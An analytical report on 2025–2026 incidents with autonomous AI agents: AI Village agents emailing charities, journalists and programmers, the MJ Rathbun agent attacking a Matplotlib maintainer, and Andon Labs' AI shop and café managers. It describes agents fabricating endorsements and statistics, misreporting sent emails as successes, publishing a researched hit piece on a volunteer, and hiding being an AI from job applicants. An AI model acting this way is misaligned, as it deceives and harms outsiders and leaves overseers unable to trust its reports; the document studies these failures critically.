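On 20 October 2025 Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". AI Village's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reproduces his message, which did not mention email. The agents built a website that helps people find out which benefits they can claim, and planned to publicise it on Reddit. Reddit's security system blocked them, and Sage told them that there might be no human helper to post for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then told the others to email charities instead. By the end of that day they had contacted more than 50 organisations.

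One charity, Heifer International, replied twice, refusing both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sage's account of the emails from November 2025, traces how the claim grew.

| Agent | What it told other charities about Heifer |
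|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool valuable, and a senior director had tested it. |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining. |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had highlighted its potential for addiction recovery programmes. |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was introducing it around the world. |

The agents' next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they advertised by email to games journalists and podcast hosts. No agent had misread a reply this time, but after the first five or ten emails, most still contained false claims. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the game as a warm-up. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had adopted it nationwide, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. According to AI Village's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like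 Wordle*, the game's final statistics showed 25 visitors.

Tekofsky reports about 300 emails in two weeks, most containing false statements. Her post originally said that the agents had "sent" them, but now says "attempted to send", because the agents had invented most of the addresses and only a few dozen emails reached anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Sage's summary of the puzzle game, according to which all 60 emails to healthcare organisations arrived. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, with a warning about possible inaccuracies, and may have relied on the agents' own claims of success. Tekofsky's figure of a few dozen is more credible, though neither figure shows how many people read the emails.

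### Separating mistakes from lies

Tekofsky doesn't call the false claims lies, because she can't tell what the agents intended. She looked for evidence in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. As of November, she had found no clear case of lying, in which an agent wrote there that it meant to deceive someone and then did so. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its user numbers, it wrote in its reasoning only that the email needed figures on growth "to demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails usually contain such figures, so the agent may have included them without considering whether it had any real ones.

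Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes a larger search, in which Sage reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. In 64 of them, about one in 1,700, an agent said it would fabricate something and then did, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken. This figure doesn't measure how often the agents deceived people, because many of the summaries presumably cover routine steps with no occasion for a lie, and an agent can mislead someone without first announcing it.

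Opus 4.1's claims about Heifer are the easiest to classify. They count as a judgment failure under the three questions, because Opus had interpreted its own rejection letter correctly. Its notes, which were in every prompt, recorded both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof, so Opus had the relevant fact in its context when it wrote that Heifer was introducing the tool worldwide. Tekofsky suggests the mechanism was "doublethink", in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing, but the classification doesn't depend on this. Haiku had a better excuse for repeating the story, since another agent had told it that Heifer approved, but nobody had told it that Heifer had adopted the tool.

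Tekofsky also describes false statements that begin as placeholders. OpenAI's o3 tended to invent plausible data when it couldn't find real data. After compressing its memory, it seemed to forget that the data was made up. An agent that later repeats such data lacks the information that it was invented, even though the agent itself caused that gap.

The agents differed in reliability. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while the seven from GPT-5 contained made-up endorsements. Seven emails are too few to establish that Gemini is more honest, particularly as the Claude agents' early emails were often accurate too. Gemini also couldn't access its email account for much of the poverty campaign.

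### A week of thank-you emails

On 22 December Binksmith gave the ten agents until the end of the week to perform "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could. In his full message, which appears in AI Village's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), he said he wanted to see kindness towards a variety of people and encouraged the agents to pursue many different ideas at once. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that it was appreciated.

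The agents divided the work within minutes. Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in other people's software, Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people who worked on AI, and Claude Opus 4.5 would thank the maintainers of free software. Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day and Opus sent 11. They followed a procedure called "Law M", waiting for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then finding the email in the Sent folder.

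Under Law M, the agents confirmed that an email had been sent, but Binksmith had asked for confirmation that someone appreciated it. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, but Sage's summary, also written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. According to the same summary, the agents sent hundreds of emails that week. GPT-5.2 wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line of its thanks to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit, which was considerate but made the required confirmation less likely.

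One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the web. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the sequence from transcripts he extracted from the Village's public replay page. The times are in UTC.

1. At 18:37 Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address. It had added ".patch" to the link for a change to Go's code on the site GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It typed the address into Gmail, and then its session ended.
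2. At 18:39 it reported that it had typed the subject line before another session ended.
3. At 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs about Pike's career but had not yet checked that they appeared on the screen.
4. At 18:43 it announced that the email had gone. The number of messages in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59.

Opus checked carefully that it had pressed the right buttons, but it did not consider in any of the four entries whether Pike would want the email. It then began looking for the next recipient and suggested Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds, both of whom Haiku had thanked the day before.

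The agents had signs that their emails might be unwelcome. Most recipients had not replied. Sage's summary says that Opus had learned to use the ".patch" method to find addresses that people hid on their profiles, and someone who hides an address may not want emails from strangers. The agents could have raised this in the group chat, where Binksmith could see it. By the rule used for HiL-Bench, continuing to send the emails was a judgment failure, although the agents may also have been bad at predicting how people would react.

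Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious, obscene reply. He objected to the money and resources spent on AI, and to being thanked for simple software by machines that used so much of both. Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* points out that Pike had already expressed scepticism about the hype around language models. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* recalls that more than four decades earlier he designed a program that posted generated text to an online discussion group and fooled many readers. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, also received an email, signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. He replied publicly in *Thanks AI!*, under the username richhickey, referring to "the best wishes of an idiot robot".

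Two recipients complained to the agents directly. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, wrote "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer, wrote that spamming people was not kindness and asked Opus to discuss this with the entire Village.

The agents probably found these complaints after Binksmith made a new rule on 26 December, although Sage's summary gives the time as 18:10 on Christmas Day. Opus listed its email to van Rossum as sent at 18:28 that day, and 15 minutes later it was still looking for people to thank. An agent that found both complaints remarked that they validated "Adam's new policy", so the policy must already have existed. The agents therefore seem to have stopped because Binksmith told them to, and then read the complaints as support for his decision.

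The new rule banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. They began preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead, which suggests that they had understood the ban as a rule about email. About half an hour later, Binksmith banned those contributions too, along with comments on GitHub. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness", which suggests that they could explain why consent mattered once someone had raised it. They also built a web form where people could ask for help and asked Binksmith to approve it, but he did not do so that day.

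### How far the emails were unprompted

In her review of the year, Tekofsky writes that the spam and the fabricated claims happened "without human prompting". A commenter on Hacker News said the email to Pike had "basically zero human involvement". Nobody at Sage asked for an email to Pike, chose him as a recipient or read the message before it went out.

Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people, and wanted confirmation that each person was pleased. Nobody told the agents to email strangers, but the goal and their Gmail accounts made it likely that some would. It was still the agents' choice, because they could also fix software or answer viewers who wrote to them, and they did some of both.

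Sage had also seen the problem before, and published its account of the 300 attempted emails on 21 November, but it still had no rule against unsolicited email when the kindness goal began a month later. Giving the agents working email and a goal that rewarded quantity, without such a rule, was a setup failure.

"Unprompted" describes the false claims more accurately. The poverty goal gave the agents a reason to seek publicity, but Binksmith's message did not encourage them to say that Heifer had adopted their tool. The pressure to succeed may have contributed, though Gemini was under the same pressure and sent truthful emails.

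### Other people's time

Willison objects to Sage letting agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He thinks Sage's discussion of errors and lies misses the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. In his view, only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticises the use of "Claude Opus 4.5" as the sender's name, because it led some people to blame Anthropic, which was not running the experiment.

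Binksmith replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not worked out how to handle it. The agents needed accounts because Sage wanted to see how they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt while the agents were pursuing the poverty goal. Hawking quotes another defence, that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

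He is probably right about the time. If 157 people each spent a minute on an email, the total would be a little over two and a half hours. But the total grows quickly if others do the same. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that seem to come from people asking an AI to find 500 recipients and write to each one individually. Those senders want publicity, while Sage wanted to learn something, but both add to the unwanted email people receive.

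The value of the research also doesn't address the objection about consent. Another Hacker News commenter called it unethical to experiment on unwilling participants. According to the notice at the bottom of Pike's email, Sage publishes conversations with its agents by default, so even someone who replied to complain could become part of the published experiment. Sage already had some experience protecting participants. When an earlier goal led the agents to recruit people for a study, Sage stepped in to keep the agents from misleading anyone about payment or ethics approval.

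Sage could have watched the agents choose recipients and write emails without delivering them, much as Andon Labs did when it played Claudius's wholesalers. But it would have learned less about how people respond. Those responses were part of what Sage wanted to study, which makes it harder to treat the recipients as bystanders.

Willison at first thought that Sage should disable the accounts instead of relying on a prompt. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free email elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. By June 2026, Sage required agents to submit the recipient and content of each message to a person at Sage, unless they were replying to someone who had contacted them first. The reviewer approves a message only if it offers the recipient substantial value, which Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated or didn't consider. This rule provides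 the human review that Willison wanted, but it still depends partly on the agents following instructions, since Sage tells them to ask for approval and not to send a message if it refuses.

Thank-you notes are a mild example of agents bothering outsiders. In 2026, one agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, and another wrote to officials on behalf of a café.

### An agent with 24 hours to reach $10

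Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security writer, published two emails from self-described AI agents in September 2026. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces the first, signed "Tenner", in full. The agent said it was an instance of Claude with a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to increase that to $10. It listed three rules: it must not use its operator's identity, must not forge documents or defeat identity checks, and must not claim to be human if someone sincerely asked.

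Tenner wrote that over twenty hours, other obstacles had always stopped it before an identity check could. Websites had rejected it with captchas, treated its network address as suspicious or deleted a post because its account was too new. Payment services would have taken days to release any money. Email was much easier. Tenner had set up its own mail server, and six of its seven outgoing messages were accepted. The Village agents had also turned to email after Reddit blocked them. Many websites try to keep automated visitors out, so an inbox that accepts messages from strangers is an easy alternative.

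The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight included instructions meant to catch AI applicants, such as a request that any bot answer a sum. The sender said it was an AI agent and had not applied to any of the sites, and suggested that Schneier might like to link to its findings. The email did not mention any rules or a target for earning money.

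Both agents disclosed what they were, as the Village agents had. They also wrote about Schneier's subject and gave him information he could check, which is more than Pike received. Schneier found the emails "vaguely coherent". Some of his readers thought Tenner had made a useful point, that honest agents face the same barriers as dishonest ones, but another called the post word salad. Tenner's three rules did not restrict whom it could contact, so it could follow them all and still write to a stranger.

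The email asked Schneier for nothing, so it isn't clear how it would have helped Tenner reach $10. The agent may have been seeking publicity, or it may have drifted from its task. The evidence is much weaker than for the Village because it all comes from the sender. The email states the goal and rules and links to the agent's own ledger, but Schneier's post includes no independent record of what the agent did. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an autonomous agent, Schneier replied "Possibly", though he thought both emails sounded like AI.

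Damien Charlotin, another commenter, argued that agents should contact third parties in some circumstances, for instance to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. This is a problem for Willison's view that only a person should decide to contact a stranger, and for Sage's approval system, because an agent with evidence against its operator can hardly ask the operator for permission to report it. Neither email to Schneier was such a case. Tenner's findings were not urgent, and nothing in its message suggests that it couldn't have asked its operator to pass them on.

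## An agent that attacked a volunteer who refused its code

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a change that the agent offered to the library. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to retaliate. If someone had, the attack would mainly be a case of a person using an agent to harass someone.

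### A small task meant for beginners

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Yue's email agent. It had its own blog and its own account on GitHub, where Matplotlib's developers work. It chose to replace a function that stacks columns of numbers with a faster equivalent. As Rathbun (2026) describes in *First Open Source Contribution*, the agent began with a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. Matplotlib's automatic tests failed almost at once, because the replacement can't combine some arrays that the original can. The agent worked out which cases were safe and cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

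Shambaugh closed the request and later described this as routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case. Coding agents had brought the project a surge of poor contributions, and its maintainers now required any new code to involve a human who could show they understood it.

The task was also reserved for beginners. In his second post, Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the change itself would have taken. The maintainers do this so that new programmers can learn on an easy but useful task. The *Policy on generative AI* of silx, another scientific software project, bans AI from easy tasks for the same reason.

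The agent had seen the label "good first issue" and planned to look for more such tasks to "build experience". But an OpenClaw agent remembers only what is in its files, so the maintainers had little reason to expect teaching it to produce a long-term colleague. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth making, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a person either.

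### What the agent found and published

The agent listed its next steps in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and his past work on Matplotlib, and found at least seven accepted changes that made the library faster. One of them had brought a 25% improvement. The agent said its own change brought a 36% improvement, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and concluded that Shambaugh was a hypocrite. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him.

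The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by an AI that could do his work and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It called the refusal prejudice and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in a comment on the closed request, then noticed that the address was wrong and replaced the comment.

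The agent's second post listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. The agent planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

Shambaugh replied on the closed request, explaining the policy and saying that a contributor who disagreed should first ask for clarification. The agent apologised there and on its blog. The blog post, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, begins "I crossed a line" in Longterm Wiki's copy. The agent wrote that maintainers have good reasons for their limits, such as review burden and trust, and that the right response to a decision that feels wrong is to ask about it. Shambaugh had already made these points in his reply, so the apology is better evidence that the agent could restate a norm than that it would have thought of it unaided. The attack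 stayed online, and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post, but that the appropriate response to what it represented was "terror". He compared the post with laboratory tests in which models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. The comparison is loose, because a blackmailer offers silence in exchange for something, and this agent published at once. Public shaming is a closer description, though the agent may still have been trying to get its code accepted.

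The agent's post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to that post rather than to his own or the full discussion. This estimate is only his impression, and some of those readers may simply have agreed that projects should judge code on its merits. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. His blog blocks AI tools, and he guessed that one had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. The site withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. According to Shambaugh's third post, the reporter apologised.

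### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, The Decoder reports in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh's fourth post quotes the operator's statement at length. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

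By this account, the operator told the agent to set its own reminders to find projects, write code and answer comments, and to blog about its work so that the operator could follow it without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". But the operator kept it running for six days after the attack, without explaining why.

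Even if all of this is true, the setup was poor. The isolated machine protected the operator from the agent, but the agent could still publish anything about anyone without approval. The operator had also discouraged it from asking for help.

The operator published the agent's personality file, SOUL.md, which OpenClaw agents read at the start of a session and can edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and to push back if humans or other AIs tried to "bully or intimidate" it. One line read "Don't stand down", but the section headed "The Only Real Rule" began with "Don't be an asshole."

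### Who decided on the attack

The operator may have directed the agent, the personality file may have made it combative, or the model may have retaliated for reasons that had little to do with the file. These explanations can overlap. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He doesn't split the 75% by whether the operator wrote the personality file or the agent had rewritten it, but he suspects a mixture.

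The easiest possibility to discount is that a person was pretending to be an agent. Shambaugh reconstructed the account's public activity, using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him, and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. A human could hardly have kept up that activity by hand, and the speed and style of the posts also suggest that a model wrote them.

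This evidence does little to rule out a human directing the agent. An operator could have typed "write a post about him" in a few seconds, and the activity afterwards would have looked the same. Willison (2026) took the agent's reply to the refusal as a sign of its autonomy, but a directed agent could also have posted that reply. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is more careful and lists the case under a title that includes "Allegedly".

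The operator's conduct is better evidence, though it is mixed. The operator admitted telling the agent not to ask, which someone inventing an excuse would have had little reason to admit. A troll would probably not have let the agent apologise, and would have enjoyed further attacks, but Shambaugh knows of none. However, the operator is anonymous, waited six days, and had an obvious interest in seeming uninvolved. The agent commented that it had received guidance only after the incident, which supports the operator, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself. It also said it had been told to work out issues with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing", while the operator claims to have told it only to act more professionally.

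One reader of Shambaugh's blog thought a person must have been involved, because the attack was too different in tone from the agent's other posts. The agent's account of its failed tests was calm and self-critical, but nobody had refused it anything at that point, so its tone then is weak evidence of how it would react to a refusal.

The personality file could explain the change in tone if it already contained the relevant lines. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and a line about free speech entered the file, so the agent may have added them as a result of the quarrel. The free speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", which suggests that a human typed it, but nothing shows when. Shambaugh also considers the possibility that the agent's character drifted gradually as it repeatedly edited the file. It had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for agents,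 and may have picked up ideas there.

The file was fairly mild, which supports the view that the attack was the model's own choice. Shambaugh notes that it had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw's standard file already encourages agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, and Shambaugh thinks those instructions could have been enough to lead an agent to write an indignant post. But he says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when asked through their websites. Because the operator kept switching models, it is unclear which one wrote the attack and whether it would have refused in another setting.

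The following evidence would help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The operator's messages to the agent before the attack | Whether anyone ordered or approved it |
| Dated versions of the personality file | Who wrote the combative lines, and whether they were there before the refusal |
| The agent's full input and reasoning when it decided to write | What it had in view, and whether it considered asking first |
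| Repeated trials of the same refusal with this file and with the standard one | How far the file made retaliation more likely |

Someone other than the operator could produce only the last of these, the trial, and would still have to guess about the model. The messages would have to come from a complete log, because an operator could otherwise leave out the important one.

On the present evidence, the most likely explanation is an undirected attack by an agent with a combative file, but the one-in-five chance of human direction is too high for the case to prove what agents do when left alone. Shambaugh argues that the distinction hardly matters, since harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That is true for the person under attack, but an operator who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know the cause. Rewriting the file won't help if the model would have retaliated anyway,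 and no change to the agent will restrain an operator who wants someone harassed.

### Why skill was not the obvious gap

If nobody directed the attack, the agent's reaction to the refusal was a judgment failure. It had missed the policy when it chose the task, and in its apology it promised to read such policies in future. But by the time it wrote the attack, it had read Shambaugh's reason for closing the request, because it quoted his explanation that the task was "intended for human contributors". Its operator habitually told it not to ask questions, but it could still have asked Shambaugh what this meant, or found another task.

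The attack also took more ability than either alternative. The agent found Shambaugh's record, picked the one comparison that made him look inconsistent, built an argument around it, and published it where other developers would see it. It could notice and fix its mistakes, such as the wrong web address. An agent with weaker research and writing skills would have done Shambaugh less harm.

One objection is that the post required less skill than it seems. Another reader called it a generic call-out adapted to the situation, and a model could have learned from the many such posts on the internet. On this view, the agent recognised a familiar kind of quarrel and responded in the usual way, but lacked the social understanding to see what a public accusation does to a person. That wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the reason it had been given, and the list of lessons suggests that it knew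 it was using research as a weapon. The invented details are a separate failing and may have been ordinary errors.

In a security test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026, an agent used false identities to press a maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. According to the Institute's paper, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Rathbun's agent had seen a real person's name, history and words, and was supposedly doing ordinary programming.

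The agent's operator could have let it submit code freely but required approval for any post about a named person, as Sage later did for the Village's emails. The operator would then have had to read one 1,100-word draft, and could have deleted it before Shambaugh knew it existed.

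## A shop and a café with AI managers, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs began two field experiments in which agents had authority over people. Luna manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Mona manages Andon Café in Stockholm. Both hired staff and approved every request for time off. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, which the company believes no AI manager had done before. Luna made this decision only after people at the company told it to look up its own rules.

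### What the agents controlled

| | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Luna, running on Claude | Mona, running on Google's Gemini |
| Opened | April 2026 | Mid-April 2026 |
| Starting money | $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| The agent's decisions | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring, shifts | Menu, suppliers, orders, permit applications, hiring |
| People's work | Serving customers, signing the lease, getting permits, arranging pay | Making and serving coffee, finding the premises |

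Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the shop at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It gave Luna money, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna works through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). To decorate the shop, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp and instructed them by phone. It then inspected their work through the cameras, paid them and left a review, according to Blockworks, which cites Andon Labs' launch post.

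Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs the staff. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company handle the pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Fortune (2026) adds that the workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. It quotes the company as saying that, for now, "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

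Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, applied for permits, wrote the menu, found suppliers and handled the daily restocking, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). It also recognized that a person had to make the coffee, and hired someone to do it. Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves* explains that Mona's scaffold activates it every 30 minutes to check email and make decisions.

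Accounts differ on which Claude model Luna runs on. SFist (2026) named Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and Stan named it again in August. But The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), which reprints an Inc. report on the dismissal, names the newer Opus 4.8. Andon Labs probably changed the model between April and August, and Stan may have repeated the older information. None of these accounts gives a date for the change. One model may therefore have tolerated most of the lateness and another recommended the dismissal, in which case the reminder was not the only change.

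### Job applicants who were not told

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and invited 20 applicants to phone interviews, according to Good Morning America. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, said Luna was sometimes "a bit too excited" and offered people a job after about three minutes, but at other times held applicants to a very high standard.

daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the launch post, reports that Luna did not mention that it was an AI when it judged that saying so would hurt its chances of hiring someone. When one applicant apologised for pointing out that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

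If the summary is accurate, this was a dishonest failure of judgment. Claudius had seemed confused when it claimed to wear a blazer, but Luna knew the relevant fact, since it gave the right answer as soon as someone raised the subject. It could have told applicants in one sentence. Tenner, the agent that wrote to Schneier, had a rule against claiming to be human if anyone sincerely asked. Luna's conduct would have satisfied that rule, which does little to protect an applicant on the phone who has no reason to ask.

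It is unclear whether anyone accepted a job without knowing that an AI was hiring them. Felix Johnson, one of the first two people hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI job scams and was "a little jarred" after his interview. Moneywise quoted him as saying, "an AI hired me." He evidently found out early, though perhaps not before the call began. Andon Labs could have had the phone system open every call with a recorded announcement instead of leaving disclosure to Luna.

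### Yes to every request

In its first report on the two agents as employers, Andon Labs counted 26 requests for time off and 27 unexcused late arrivals across the shop and the café. The agents approved all the requests and issued no warnings for the late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. Seven of the requests came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the shop closed, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). LobsterBlog seems to be written by an AI agent and relies on other people's reporting, so its details are less certain.

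The agent may have been right to approve some of those requests. An employer should give someone who is ill the day off, even at an hour's notice and even if the shop has to close. Approving all 26 is harder to defend, because an agent that never refuses isn't considering the shop's needs. It could also have looked for someone to swap shifts before giving up a day's sales.

Leniency could harm the employees too. One of them wanted to save for a car and asked to work every day in May, and Luna agreed. California law restricts such schedules and can require extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. TechFeed says the arrangement may have broken the law, and LobsterBlog says it did. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been liable. Luna later wrote, "I was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one." The remark is shrewd, but it doesn't show that Luna would act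 differently. Claudius also explained well what was wrong with its discounts, and was offering them again within days.

LobsterBlog reports that the agents paid above market rates and raised their offers when people asked. One agent offered to send an employee some of its own money through Venmo, a payment app, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had also invented a Venmo account. The offer looks more like a friendly remark the agent didn't check than an attempt to deceive.

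Luna could also be strict. After a still image from the shop's camera showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. Claw Times, citing NBC News, quotes Petersson calling this "dystopian". *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that when an employee announced a trip to a store while nobody else was in the shop, Luna replied with the word "STOP". In both cases Luna was reacting to one visible event. With lateness, each late arrival was easy to forgive, and the problem appeared only when someone added them up.

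Employees' opinions of their manager also varied. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote the handbook six days before it hired the employee it later dismissed. Under the handbook, an employee with three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days was supposed to receive a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought snacks with the company card after Luna had withdrawn its permission.

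The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days, the handbook required a written warning by then. It is unclear whether the late arrivals counted as "unexcused" under the handbook, because LobsterBlog reports that the agents answered every one with "no worries", which an employee could reasonably take as excusing the lateness.

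Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The reports give this sequence for what followed:

1. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
2. Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning. TechFeed describes this as a verbal warning, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* calls it a formal one.
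3. The person at Andon Labs pointed out that the employee had already received formal warnings.
4. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal. Its reasons were the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative it suggested a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

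Stan writes that Luna had given the employee progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training over several months. This is hard to reconcile with the report that nobody received a warning. The two accounts could both be right if the warnings came after Andon Labs had finished its count of 27, but the reports don't date the warnings.

Barmann suspects that the company led Luna to its decision. LobsterBlog, citing an article in Time, claims that Luna agreed only after the manager had made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" does hint at an answer, but Luna at first recommended a warning, which was the correct next step under the handbook for someone who had not yet had one. It changed its recommendation after learning that the employee had already been warned, which was a relevant fact as well as a form of pressure. Asking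 Luna only to compare the attendance records with the handbook would have shown whether the facts alone were enough for it to recommend dismissal.

### Why nothing happened until someone asked

Losing the handbook was a capability gap, but it explains only part of the delay. Luna didn't need a written policy to see that opening an hour late loses customers, and nothing suggests it was unaware of the late arrivals as they happened.

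A further explanation is that the model acts only when the scaffold gives it something to respond to. A message saying that someone is running late calls for a reply, and "no worries" politely closes the matter, but nothing prompts the model to check whether this is the third time in a month. To notice that, Luna would have had to keep a full record and consult it without being prompted, and it kept only about a third of the record. By the seventeenth late arrival, a human manager would also have been irritated by the earlier ones.

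A timer can prompt an agent to check attendance. Mona's scaffold already woke it every 30 minutes, but a general instruction to check for things to do still relies on the agent to think of attendance. A weekly task to compare the record of shifts with the handbook would be more reliable, and would resemble the checks that helped Claudius stop quoting prices without research. The task wouldn't prevent leniency, because Luna could read the record and forgive everyone again, but it would show whether leniency was the cause.

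Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. The more capable models recommended it more consistently. Three runs per model is a small sample, since a model that recommended dismissal half the time would have a one in eight chance of doing so in all three. The company later added GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering users, which recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

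Andon Labs apparently asked each model for a verdict in these replays, so they measured how willing it was to dismiss someone once the question had come up. They don't show whether a more capable model would have raised the question itself. To test that, Andon Labs would have to give each model the weeks of messages as they arrived and see whether it mentioned the lateness unasked.

The search for a replacement gave Luna another chance to be careful, and Andon Labs replayed that too.

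| Stage | What Luna did | What happened in 21 replays |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment of an applicant with several warning signs | Recommended hiring | All 21 recommended hiring |
| After a reminder of the dismissed employee's conduct | Tried to reach the applicant's references | 18 wanted to check references first |
| After no reference could be reached | Gave a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring | 17 recommended hiring |

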